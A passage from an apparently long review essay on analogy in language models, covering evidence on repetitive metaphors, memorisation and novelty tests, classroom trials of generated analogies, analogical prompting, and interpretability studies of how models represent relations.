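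Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and format, so they will be similar even if their ideas differ. When the researchers compared answers that expressed different ideas in reply to the same request, 20 to 32% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction.

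They also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of them. The rest were spread thinly across many other comparisons, including sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and candles. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Models strongly favour some comparisons but also produce others, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety.

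A model's favourite analogy need not be a copy of something it saw often. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions on about a thousand examples, 30 of them metaphors on unrelated topics. The trained model had clear favourites for most of the topics they tested, including the river for time, though none of these had been in the examples. They then added an example that paired the exact test instruction, "Write a metaphor about time", with an answer comparing time to a sandwich. The model trained with this example never used the sandwich, and it compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. Changing this took five to seven copies of the example.

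So one exposure to an odd metaphor late in training isn't enough to make a model repeat it, and the river metaphor must have come from the earlier training on general text. Fortier and colleagues report a preliminary finding that a metaphor's frequency in that text does not by itself predict which metaphors models use most. They did not analyse the text directly, so nobody yet knows why models use the river metaphor so often.

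### What the memorisation check tests

Shen and colleagues checked whether their models were working from memory. According to the main text, they hid some of the words in each of the dataset's sentences and asked the models to restore them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, restoring 14% of the sentences exactly when it could see 80% of the words. According to the appendix, the check was narrower. It covered only AnaloBench and the closed models, which saw the beginning of a text and had to continue it. The researchers conclude that none of the models had a problem with memorised data.

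This check covers the dataset's sentences rather than the analogies that the models wrote in reply. A model that had never seen the dataset would pass because it could not restore those sentences, yet it could still answer "Don't judge a person" from memory with "Don't judge a book by its cover", a proverb far older than AnaloBench. The low score therefore does not show whether the book, the quiet river or any other answer already existed.

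Even for the dataset's sentences, exact restoration is a rough test of memorization. It misses a memorized sentence if the model gets one word wrong, and it counts a short sentence as memorized if the model correctly guesses the ending without having seen it. Checking whether the generated analogies were memorized would require searching the model's training text for each comparison, in any wording.

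### Pairs that nobody would have compared

Shuffled alphabets made recall less useful for solving letter puzzles. The closest equivalent for generated analogies is to pick the target and source at random, since few random pairs will have a stock comparison. Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) tested 35 models this way in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, and the study's latest version includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A solver had to write two chains of true statements, one about the target and one about the source, with the same relations in the same order. It then had to use something from one to invent something new in the other.

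Given a blue whale and a mattress, Claude Fable 5 wrote that a whale's skin hosts barnacles, which feed on plankton, and that a mattress's cover hosts dust mites, which feed on flakes of skin. People clean mattresses with vacuum cleaners, so the model invented a drone that grooms whales. It seems unlikely that the model copied this analogy whole from its training text.

On average, the models produced a valid pair of chains 53% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 87% of the time. The 75 human participants succeeded 33% of the time, but skipped items counted as failures and the required format was strict, so people may be better at this than their score. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the statements were true, which may have favoured models from the same company.

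These results are some of the best evidence that models can build a mapping they haven't memorised, though the mappings are fairly simple. "Hosts" and "feeds on" form a chain, but they don't depend on one another as force, mass and distance do in the solar system, and the mattress analogy doesn't help explain whales. Schapiro and colleagues also measured originality by comparing each answer with other answers to the same pair, not with the training text. They acknowledge that this can't guarantee an idea is new to humanity.

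Repetition was much rarer in this study than in the one by Shen and colleagues. Of the inventions made by analogy, 2.6% shared two or more properties with another model's invention for the same pair. This may be because the researchers chose both subjects, so the models could not keep using the same source.

*Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (Liu, Dubova and colleagues, 2026) also used random pairs, as prompts for invention. In the study, 140 people and seven models thought of new features for everyday products. Half the ideas had to borrow from a random source, such as a cactus for a backpack, and the others started from something users need. Human raters found people's ideas more original when they borrowed from a random source. The source had no overall effect on the models' ideas, which were rated more original than people's even without it. Only the highest-rated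 models benefited, and only from the more distant sources. Models tended to borrow how a source works, while people tended to borrow its surface features. However, a high originality rating doesn't establish that an idea is new, because an idea that already exists can still surprise a rater.

### Searching for earlier versions

A literature search can partly establish whether an idea is new to people. Shen, Druckmann and Zou had three models propose solutions to 50 biomedical research problems. A search program found the ten most relevant papers for each solution, and a model judge decided whether anyone had already applied that solution to that problem. When the prompt only asked for a solution, 2 to 9% counted as new, depending on the model. Asking for a solution from another field raised this to 22 to 38%, and asking the model to work out an analogy first raised it to 50 to 69%.

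In Shen, Druckmann and Zou's study, four researchers in the field also compared pairs of solutions and chose the one based on an explicit analogy as more novel 78% of the time. However, they found only 67% of these solutions reasonable, compared with 86% of the other solutions from outside the field, so some may be new because they aren't worth trying. Ten papers can also miss earlier work, and the search looked for uses of the solution, not for the analogy behind it. Still, this is the most direct test of newness among these studies. The four-term study could show only that some of the models' answers were missing from a small human sample.

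A search of the training text could show whether a model had seen an analogy before, but only for models whose developers publish that text. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) uses the open training text of the OLMo models to measure how unusual a passage's word sequences are. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) combines a similar measure with a quality score, which would catch varied nonsense like G2's. Neither method is enough for analogies, because two passages can make the same analogy with no words in common, as in "ligase is like glue" and "the enzyme sticks broken strands together". A researcher would need to find passages that mention both the target and the source, or synonyms for them, and then read those passages to check whether they compare the two.

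### Targets too new to have a stock analogy

Researchers can also choose targets that appeared after the model's training ended. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) did this with news articles. The models' articles overlapped with existing web text almost twice as much when the events were in the training data as when they came later. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) tested judgments about rule-breaking with stories that were not online until after the models' training.

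No published study appears to have compared a model's explanatory analogies for scientific findings from before and after its training. Such a study would be easy to run. Researchers could match the findings for difficulty and have people rate the analogies without knowing which findings came later. The model would have to work without web access, since press releases about new findings often include an analogy. If the ratings were similar, stock analogies could not explain the model's success with the later findings.

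Invented targets would give more control, because the researcher decides what there is to know about them. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested models on the rules of made-up languages, then searched eight large collections of training text for the distinctive phrases and answers. The search found none of them, only scattered fragments and a paraphrase of one instruction out of about 17 in one rule. The same method should work for analogies. A researcher could describe an imaginary organ or machine, confirm that nothing like the description appears in an open model's training text, and ask the model for a source to compare it with. It would be hard to invent something that isn't a familiar system under another name, and a model that recognised a disguised atom could answer with the solar system.

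## Whether generated analogies help those who use them

An analogy helps a student if they know more after reading it, whether or not it is new. Novelty measures and quality ratings don't show whether that happens. Raters often know the target already, so they can't easily tell what a beginner would learn from the text. In *Exploring AI-powered Multimodal Analogies for Science Education*, Sehgal, Bhavya and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 biology analogies, such as one between a plant's cell wall and a castle wall, and had the image model DALL-E 3 illustrate them. The researchers found the pictures useful, but they did the judging themselves, and three of them were graduate students in computer science.

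Ratings don't reliably show whether an analogy helps people, because someone can learn nothing from a highly rated analogy and still get ideas from a flawed one. To test whether an analogy helps, researchers have to give it to people with something to learn or solve and compare them with similar people who don't receive it. Ideally, the comparison group reads an equally long explanation without an analogy, because extra reading may itself help. Few studies have done this.

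### A school test of GPT-4o's analogies

*Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (Shao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o's analogies on students at a Chinese high school. GPT-4o wrote three analogies for each of ten concepts, five from physics and five from biology. Three of the researchers checked all 30 and found only 16 correct. In some of the rest, objects behaved in ways that broke physical laws or common sense. Others misrepresented the concept or gave the same object different roles in different places.

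The researchers then added four rules to the prompt, including one against changing an object's role. GPT-4o still got 16 out of 30 right. When it picked the best of its three attempts for each concept, 6 of its 10 picks were correct.

All five biology analogies that GPT-4o picked were sound. In physics, three were wrong, one was an example rather than an analogy, and one was correct but required students to imagine things that don't exist. A physics teacher at the school thought GPT-4o was trying to find a counterpart for every feature of a concept. A nuclear chain reaction is like a row of falling dominoes, but nothing in everyday life resembles mass turning into energy. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, although Barakat and Kochmar wrote in 2026 that models still struggle to match the quality of human analogies.

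Shao and colleagues tested the analogies on 49 students, aged 15 to 17, using four concepts the students had not yet studied. The analogies for the immune response and blood sugar regulation were sound, the one for wave-particle duality was imaginative, and the one for nuclear fission and fusion was incorrect. The researchers randomly split the students into two groups. Both groups received the textbook explanations, and one also received the analogies, printed before the explanations. Each student answered five multiple-choice questions per concept, 20 in total, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Excluding five incomplete papers left 22 students in each group.

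| | Accuracy of students with analogies | Their confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biology (10 questions) | Higher (p = 0.042) | Higher |
| Physics (10 questions) | No clear difference | Higher |
| Wave-particle duality (5 of the physics questions) | No clear difference | Higher (p = 0.025) |
| One question on blood sugar | No difference (p = 1) | Higher (p = 0.034) |

A p-value of 0.042 means that if the analogies made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Researchers usually accept anything under 5%. But Shao and colleagues tested two subjects, and a common correction for two tests lowers the limit to 2.5%, which the biology result exceeds. The biology result is encouraging but needs repeating with more students.

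The contrast between biology and physics is harder to interpret. Biology had two good analogies, while physics had a wrong one and a strange one, so the study can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the analogy's quality. The students suggested that length also mattered, because the physics explanations were short enough to understand unaided, while the biology ones were long. One student said the analogies helped to "get an overview and quickly identify key terms". A plain summary might have done that just as well, but no group received one.

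### A sound analogy that misled

On one question about the immune response, students with the analogy scored 27 percentage points lower than those without it, a difference of about six students. According to the textbook, B cells are among the cells that recognise antigens, the molecules that mark something as foreign, and plasma cells release the antibodies that eliminate these antigens. The analogy covered the release of antibodies but left out how antigens are recognised. Some students then chose the answer that plasma cells recognise antigens.

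Nothing in the analogy was false, and the researchers had put it in their best category. Two of the four students they interviewed from this group said they read the analogy first, answered the questions, and didn't go back to the textbook if the answer seemed clear, which could explain the mistake. A gap of six students on one question could be due to chance, but the wrong answers match what the analogy left out. The same analogy seems to have helped with two other questions about the immune response (p = 0.067 for each), so a single quality score would hide much of its effect.

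Students' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, whether they had the analogies or only the textbook. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was never above 0.2 for any concept. The analogies raised confidence without making it more reliable. That could do harm outside a test, because a student who feels sure has less reason to reread the textbook. Shao and colleagues conclude that such analogies are not yet suitable for students working without a teacher.

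### Adults learning about AI

*LLM-Generated Personalized Analogies to Foster AI Literacy in Adult Novices* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an online study of 60 adults, found a similar gap between confidence and quiz scores. Participants studied linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, and convolutional neural networks, which are often used to recognise images. Half read analogies that GPT-4 had tailored to their interests and knowledge. The others read ordinary teaching material from a free online course, which combined standard explanations with some general analogies.

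Both groups improved by about the same amount on the quiz, 2.56 points with personalised analogies and 2.64 without. Yet the people with personalised analogies reported grasping the ideas faster and feeling more able to explain them. They also enjoyed the material more.

Participants also explained the concepts in writing before and after the lesson, and experts scored the explanations.

| Criterion | Personalised analogies, before and after | Standard material, before and after |
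|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 1.05 → 2.81 | 0.92 → 1.99 |
| Application | 0.20 → 2.04 | 0.24 → 0.96 |
| Accuracy | 1.00 → 1.87 | 1.02 → 2.06 |

The personalised analogies may have helped people discuss and apply the concepts, which a multiple-choice quiz could miss, but these people's explanations were no more accurate than the other group's. The quiz statistics also need caution, because the paper repeats each group's average gain as the test statistic, apparently by mistake. The paper's claim of better long-term memory is based on people's own reports that they could still recall the material. This is weak evidence because self-reports and quiz scores disagreed in this study.

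Ye and Wu (2025), in *Can LLMs Teach Human Learners to Understand Concepts Through Analogies?*, report more positive early findings, with better comprehension after tutoring by analogy. But their method allows for simulated students as well as real ones, and a simulated student's improvement is weak evidence that a person would improve.

### Twelve lessons with a teacher in charge

Shao and colleagues also ran a one-week trial in which teachers decided what to use. A physics teacher and a biology teacher each taught the same two classes of 25 students, whose entrance exam scores were similar. In one class they used GPT-4o's analogies, and in the other they taught as usual. The trial had twelve lessons, three per teacher in each class.

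The researchers offered the teachers 13 analogies. The teachers used six and changed three of those. For example, the physics teacher kept a comparison of average velocity to a video and instantaneous velocity to a snapshot. GPT-4o had suggested a jigsaw puzzle to explain how a calculation can divide a motion into tiny steps, but the teacher replaced it with the pixels on a screen because students knew screens better. The biology teacher rejected a high-speed lift as an analogy for proteins that speed up reactions. The lesson also covered proteins that transport substances, and because a lift carries things, students might have confused the two kinds of protein.

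Both teachers thought the class with analogies did better. The physics teacher reported that the analogy class outscored the other by nearly 20% on a ten-question homework and seemed more attentive. In biology, most students in the analogy class could summarise what proteins do, while many in the other class copied phrases from the textbook. The biology teacher saw no clear difference on a more straightforward topic, how proteins lose their shape.

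These reports can't show how much the analogies contributed. The teachers knew which class had them and may have taught it with more energy or judged it more kindly. With only one class in each condition, any other difference between the classes could explain the homework results. The comparison lessons also had no planned analogies, so a teacher's own analogies might have worked equally well.

The trial is better evidence of how teachers work with a model's suggestions. In one case, GPT-4o compared the reaction that joins amino acids into a protein to mixing building materials. The biology teacher found that this missed the point, but the mention of buildings led to a better analogy, in which joining three amino acids is like knocking down the walls between three classrooms. Each join removes a water molecule, just as joining two rooms removes a wall.

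In a later trial, six teachers used an analogy-writing tool for a week, and each marked between 40% and 80% of its output as useful, fixable or inspiring. The biology teacher saved some of the bad analogies for students to search for errors. Teachers can spot these errors because they know the subject, but a student working alone may miss them.

### Analogies that students make themselves

Sirnoorkar and colleagues argue that students should build their own analogies. Students who make a comparison know which parts they matched, so they should more easily see where the match fails. They can also choose a source they know well, and the attempt may expose gaps in their understanding of the target. Earlier research supports parts of this argument. In one study they cite, trainee teachers who made their own analogies for thermodynamics took more responsibility for their learning.

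Most students in the physics course did not use an analogy without being directly asked for one, while the chatbots nearly always did. Of the 839 students who explained the Morse curve as if to a second grader, 501 made no comparison, and another 15 mentioned only a surface similarity, such as the curve looking like a slide. Those who used an analogy most often chose a spring, which appeared in the diagram they were shown. Only 37 students used more than one analogy, compared with 190 of the chatbots' answers.

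When the students had to use an everyday interest of their own, nearly all produced an analogy, with sources ranging from football to beekeeping. Even among those who found this difficult, 97% produced one. So most students could make an analogy but had lacked a reason to look for one.

The quality varied, as it did for the chatbots. One student compared the atoms to a cat and a campfire. The cat burns if it gets too close and feels no warmth if it is too far away, so it settles in between, and moving it from there takes effort. This analogy includes the repulsion that the chatbot's tug-of-war lacked. A beekeeper compared the curve to a bee that is attracted to a flower and lands on it. Nothing pushes the bee away at close range, so the analogy has the same fault as the tug-of-war.

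Some students noticed gaps in their knowledge. One found the second-grader task hard because "I really don't have a good enough grasp of the subject". But Sirnoorkar and colleagues did not test whether making an analogy improved anyone's understanding of the curve, or compare students who made analogies with students who only read them. They suggest having students criticise a chatbot's analogies alongside their own, which would make use of the analogies a chatbot can easily produce while still requiring work from the students. To test this fairly, researchers could give one group this task and another group only the chatbot's analogies, then ask both about the repulsion between the atoms.

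### Analogies for design problems

Someone solving an open-ended problem may be able to use a looser analogy than a biology student can. *Fluid Transformers and Creative Analogies* (Ding, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023), an early study with GPT-3, tested whether analogies helped people rethink design problems. The prompt divided each problem into the people involved, their situation, their goal and the obstacle. It also included one worked example, based on Duncker's tumour problem.

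In the main experiment, 110 people each worked on one of six problems. They first added details to the problem and proposed a solution. Then they read an analogy, compared it with the problem, said what they would change in their understanding of the problem, and proposed another solution. Each person did this with two analogies, giving 220 responses.

In one problem, travel agencies could not find staff when they reopened after the pandemic. GPT-3 compared this to a farmer who is allowed to use pesticides again but cannot afford them. This suggested a different cause of the shortage to one participant, who argued that the agencies' real obstacle was also money. They couldn't afford to pay staff after being closed for so long, and without staff they couldn't earn money.

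Participants rated the analogies a median of 4 out of 5 for helpfulness. In 185 responses (84%) they added something to the problem, and in 23 (10%) they rejected part of it, as the participant did with the staff shortage. Nearly all of those 23 also added something. The median rating rose from 3 for the first analogy to 4 for the second, perhaps because people needed practice.

The instructions asked people what they might add or change, which makes the 84% less impressive. No group answered the same question without an analogy, and the researchers did not score whether the new solutions were better. The helpfulness ratings are self-reports, and self-reports were unreliable in the business-problem experiment with the doctor and the dolphins.

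Expert judgment did not predict which analogies people would find helpful. Before the experiment, a researcher marked the analogies that seemed likely to be useful, but these marks had almost no correlation with participants' ratings (−0.03). This was a weak test, because only one researcher did the marking and most of the analogies in the experiment had been marked. A possible reason for the result is that, for this kind of work, a weak mapping is enough to get someone to think beyond their first idea. One participant said the analogies seemed "a bit random and not the best fit" but had shown the problem from a slightly different angle.

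Some analogies could also upset people. Five reviewers checked 108 analogies for harmful content, and 28 were flagged by at least one reviewer. Most of these described distressing situations, such as a difficult birth or an abusive relationship, and one used stereotypes about Africa. The reviewers had very different standards; one flagged a single analogy and another flagged 27.

### Can one model's analogies help another?

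Before the school study, two of its researchers tried a similar experiment with language models in place of students. In *Boosting Scientific Concepts Understanding*, Yuan, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had a stronger model explain a scientific concept by analogy. They then put the analogy in the prompt of a weaker model, which answered a multiple-choice question about the concept. The weaker model's parameters stay the same, so it learns nothing lasting from the analogy.

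The table gives scores on 270 school science questions from a test called ARC. One question is worth about 0.4 percentage points.

| Model answering | No help | Told to reason step by step | With GPT-4's analogy | With its own analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 88.9% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.3% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 77.0% | 78.9% | 80.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 77.0% |
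| Vicuna 13B | 37.8% | 55.6% | 63.8% | 55.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 25.6% | 34.4% | 35.6% | 35.4% |

GPT-4's analogies helped Vicuna 13B considerably, but most of the other gains over step-by-step reasoning are small. GPT-3.5 answered only three more questions correctly. Analogies from weaker teacher models could also lower scores. Gemini scored 88.9% on its own but only about 85% with analogies from Claude 3 Sonnet or Mixtral.

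Yuan and colleagues also compared different forms of analogy. The shortest was a single comparison, such as likening thermal equilibrium to a balancing scale. A longer one described children who trade balloons until they all have about the same number. Human checkers accepted all the short analogies they saw but fewer of the long ones, particularly for advanced topics. Yet the longer forms generally helped the models more. This is probably because a few words leave little room for mistakes but also convey little information.

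The longer analogies also state facts about the target, so it is unclear whether the comparison itself helped. One question is which particle an atom could lose with the least loss of mass. GPT-4's analogy for the atom states that protons and neutrons make up the nucleus and compares electrons to planets around the sun. A plain paragraph about the atom might have helped just as much, but the study did not test one. The results for models' own analogies raise the same doubt. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B did better with their own analogies than with GPT-4's, although their own could hardly have given them new facts. Perhaps writing about the concept first made the models more likely to use what they had learned in training.

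### Writing examples before solving a problem

*Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023) turned a similar idea into a general method called analogical prompting. The model is prompted to recall a few related problems and write out their solutions before solving the original. Nobody has to supply worked examples, and the model can fit its examples to each problem.

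One test problem concerned an airline crew of six with three steak meals and three fish meals. If the crew get the meals at random, what is the chance that both pilots get fish? GPT-3.5 first wrote three problems about drawing coloured balls or marbles from a container. In one of them, a bag holds five red balls and three blue ones, and the chance of drawing two reds is

5/8 × 4/7 = 5/14

The fish meals correspond to the red balls and the two pilots to the two draws. The same steps then give the answer for the crew:

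3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5

Such examples are much closer to the target than the solar system is to the atom, since both problems are about probability. The method therefore tests whether a model benefits from similar exercises, which is a narrower question than whether it can find a distant source.

Yasunaga and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 on mathematics, programming and logic. When the models generated their own examples, accuracy was about 4 points higher on average than with standard methods, such as telling the model to think step by step or giving it fixed examples. In programming, the model sometimes followed the details of an example too closely, so they had it write a short tutorial on the main ideas before the examples.

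These gains don't show that the models drew on the examples by analogy. *Relevant or Random* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2024) kept the method but had GPT-3.5 write either relevant problems or unrelated ones, including biology questions such as how photosynthesis works. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and on five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests.

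| Examples that GPT-3.5 wrote | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant problems | 71.5% | 33.3% | 63.2% |
| Random problems of the same type | 75.1% | 36.3% | 60.4% |
| Random problems of another type | 76.3% | 34.1% | 56.4% |
| Biology questions | 75.3% | 34.6% | 61.7% |

GPT-3.5 did better on mathematics problems with every kind of irrelevant example than with relevant ones. An example about photosynthesis has no useful mapping onto a problem about sharing apples, so any benefit from such examples did not come from analogy. On the BIG-Bench tasks, however, relevant examples did best on average. Qin and colleagues did not test the model without examples, because the earlier study had covered that comparison, so their figures can't show whether generating irrelevant examples is better than generating none.

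The researchers found a likely reason for the mathematics result. Problems that resemble a hard problem tend to be hard themselves, and GPT-3.5 often got its own examples wrong. When the researchers checked 50 examples of each kind for MATH, 62% of the relevant ones were correct, compared with 86% of the random maths problems.

Next they replaced the answers in GPT-3.5's examples with GPT-4's and gave the examples back to GPT-3.5. The new answers raised its MATH score from 37.0% to 44.4% when the examples were relevant, but only from 39.2% to 40.0% when they were random maths problems. On GSM8K, the two kinds of examples led to about equal scores. Relevance seems to help on harder problems after all, provided that the examples are correct.

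Qin and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of the examples is the key factor, but scores fell by only 1 to 4 points when they replaced the answers with random numbers. Part of the gain from GPT-4's answers may therefore have come from better explanations of the method, which a stronger model can supply.

GPT-3.5 and the other models in these experiments are now old, and prompting newer reasoning models to write examples first may help them less. The control with irrelevant examples is still worth copying. Yuan and colleagues could have given the weaker model an analogy for the wrong concept, and a classroom study could give some students an equally long text about the immune system with no comparison in it.

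## What studies of models' internal workings add

A model can reach the right answer to an analogy problem by word association, so a right answer doesn't show that it compared relations. To exclude such cases, Lee and colleagues dropped every problem that a model could answer without the second term ("Jane Austen" in "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to") or without the whole first pair. This filter rules out one shortcut in four-term analogies, but it can't be applied to a paragraph comparing the atom to the solar system, which has no first pair to remove.

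With an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can also examine how the model computes its answer. For example, they can check whether the computation represents the relation between a book and its author, and whether the answer depends on that representation.

### Probes and interventions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers that revise it. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations.

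A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Lee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B pairs of stories and trained probes to tell whether the second story was analogous to the first or only shared its nouns. Probes on the middle layers were right 82.9% of the time, against 50% by chance. But the non-analogous stories shared many nouns with the first story and the analogous ones shared few, so a probe could succeed just by detecting shared words. The researchers left out the randomly chosen non-analogous stories that were in the original test. Including them would have made this shortcut much less useful.

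Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present, because the probe is a separate classifier and the model's later layers may not use the information it detects. For example, *COMPASS* (2026), a paper on locating reasoning in language models, reports that several attention heads carry a signal of whether the model's answer is correct, but that altering most of them doesn't change the answer.

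To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers need to intervene by changing its activations and checking whether the answer changes. Lee and colleagues stopped the end of the prompt from drawing on particular earlier words. Accuracy changed little when they blocked "Persuasion", but fell when they blocked "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers. This makes sense because a transformer processes text from left to right and can't determine how the first two terms are related until it reaches the second.

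Researchers also tried to repair wrong answers in three models. Replacing the first pair with one from a solved problem corrected 32 to 38% of the wrong answers. For the rest, they copied activations from the second word (such as "Jane Austen") to the word "as", which corrected another 26 to 38%. In those cases the model had apparently worked out the relation but failed to apply it to the new word. The second figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the best.

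### Concept vectors

If a model compares relations, it might represent "opposite of" in the same way regardless of the words or question format. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, looked for such representations in four Llama and Qwen models. They tested seven relations, including opposites and cause and effect, and presented each as open questions in English and in another language, and as multiple choice. They treat two word pairs with the same relation, such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", as an analogy.

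Two methods can find important attention heads. The first takes a prompt with scrambled examples, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?", and replaces one head's activations with those from an intact prompt. If "dirty" becomes more likely, that head affects the answer. The second looks for heads whose activations are similar whenever the relation is the same, even in different formats. Summing the outputs of the first group of heads gives a function vector, and summing those of the second gives a concept vector.

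The two groups had none of their top five heads in common in any of the models, and at most four of their top twenty. The heads that represented a relation most abstractly were therefore mostly not the ones that produced the answer.

The researchers then added each vector to Llama 3.1 70B's activations. The prompt mixed examples of opposites with examples of French translation and ended with "salty". Without the intervention, the model gave "sweet" a probability of 2% and favoured the French translation. The table shows the results of adding vectors for "opposite".

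| Format the vector came from | Largest effect of the function vector | Largest effect of the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 points | "sweet" +49 points |
| Open questions in French | Start of a French word for "sweet" +31 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector carried the old format along with the relation, while the concept vector carried mostly the relation. But the concept vector worked only when the prompt contained examples of opposites. The earlier study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), found that adding the concept vector to a prompt without examples led Llama 3.1 70B to the right answer only 2% of the time, compared with 58% for the function vector. It also found that the concept vector could represent the right relation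 when the model's answer was wrong.

The 2025 study found no stable representation of "next" or "previous", although the 70B model was 98% accurate on familiar lists such as the days of the week. On letter-string puzzles, the model's accuracy fell from 35% with the ordinary alphabet to zero when the researchers moved 10 or 20 of its letters. The lack of a general representation of "next" could explain this drop, and would be a different problem from the difficulty with counting that Webb and colleagues found in GPT-4. However, the method detects only geometrically simple representations, so the model may have had a more complicated one.

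### When probes do better than prompts

*When Models Know More Than They Say* compares what probes find in a model with what the model answers when asked. One task was to identify stories that illustrate the same proverb as a given story. The other was to identify phrases that form a rhetorical parallel with a given phrase from a Latin sermon by Augustine, as "life might die" does with "health might be wounded". The "analogies" in the second task are mostly a matter of grammar and style.

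The score is average precision, which is 1 when all the right candidates come first. If there are two right candidates and they come first and fourth, the score is

(1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75

| Method | Stories | Latin phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| The same model, prompted | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.82 | 0.91 |

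The researchers conclude that the small model represents the rhetorical parallels but can't use them when prompted. But parallel phrases tend to be close together in a sermon, and ranking the candidates by distance alone scored 0.98. The probe used activations from a model that had read the whole sermon, so they may well have included each phrase's position. The prompted models saw the candidates in random order, which hid their positions. The gap between the probe's 0.93 and the 0.18 from prompting may therefore come largely from information that only the probe had.

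When prompted, the model ranked a right story above a wrong one 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The two scores of 0.35 for the stories therefore don't show that it has even a weak grasp of the analogies.

### A mechanism in a small transformer

Training a model from scratch on invented facts avoids the problem of not knowing what text it was trained on. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, define analogy as matching the members of two sets that have the same relations among them. Their main model had one layer and learned three kinds of fact: how members of a set are related, what follows from combining two relations, and which members of the two sets correspond. The symbol *f* meant "the counterpart of". The researchers held back some correspondences for testing.

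The trained model seemed to find a counterpart by adding vectors. Here is how that would work for the atom, with made-up vectors of two numbers instead of the model's 128.

1. Training places the parts of the two systems in matching arrangements. The sun is at (1, 4) and the planet at (3, 1), while the nucleus is at (5, 5) and the electron at (7, 2).
2. Training also teaches the model that the sun's counterpart is the nucleus. The vector for *f* becomes the step between them, (4, 1).
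3. The model receives "planet *f*", a combination it has never seen. Its attention head copies the planet's vector to the position of *f*.
4. The model adds the two vectors: (3, 1) + (4, 1) = (7, 2).
5. The closest member is the electron, so that is the answer.

This is the same arithmetic as in the parallelogram model of word analogies. It works only if the planet and the electron are already in matching positions, and the model has to learn those positions from the relations within each set.

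The model first memorised the facts, then learned to combine relations, and only late in training learned to find counterparts it had not seen. Mid-sized models, with vectors of 128 or 256 numbers, succeeded more often than larger ones with 512, and smaller ones with 64 almost never succeeded. In some runs the model later lost the ability.

By default there were only ten correspondences and the researchers held back one, so each run tested very little. The method also worked with 100 members in total, which makes a lucky result less likely, but it failed when the researchers held back 90% of the correspondences.

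The researchers then looked for the same mechanism in Gemma 2, a pretrained language model. The prompt described two sets of numbered items with matching relations and asked for one item's counterpart. The 2-billion-parameter version gave the right answer a probability of 74%. That probability fell to 27% when they changed the symbols for the relations and the counterpart, and to 9% when they removed the brackets and letters that marked the items. GPT-4 had similar trouble with the digit matrices when the gap was moved, which also left the relations unchanged.

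As Gemma's confidence in the right answer rose from layer to layer, the vectors of corresponding items moved closer together. The researchers saw the same pattern with 868 ordinary-language analogy questions. But the mechanism does not strictly require these vectors to be close. In the example above, the vectors for planet and electron can be far apart as long as the step between them matches the one from sun to nucleus. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational and that interventions would be a stronger test.

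### Passing a property from one thing to another

*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) defines analogy more broadly, as inferring that two things that share some properties are likely to share another. For example, a model learns that chairs and sofas are both used for resting and that a sofa is furniture. It has to infer that a chair is furniture.

A proof for a simplified transformer shows that learning a property two things share can give them nearly identical vectors. Once the model has learned that sofas and chairs are both for resting, whatever it then learns about sofas also applies to chairs. But if it learns that a sofa is furniture before it learns that sofas are for resting, the vectors stay unrelated and the inference fails. In experiments with invented facts, a small GPT-2 model succeeded 100% of the time when it learned the shared property first and 0.7% of the time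 when it learned that property last.

The effect was weaker in pretrained models that the researchers trained further on everyday facts.

| Model | All facts together | Category learned last | Link learned last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

These models had presumably read that chairs are furniture long before the experiment, which may be why they did much better than the theory predicts when they learned the link last.

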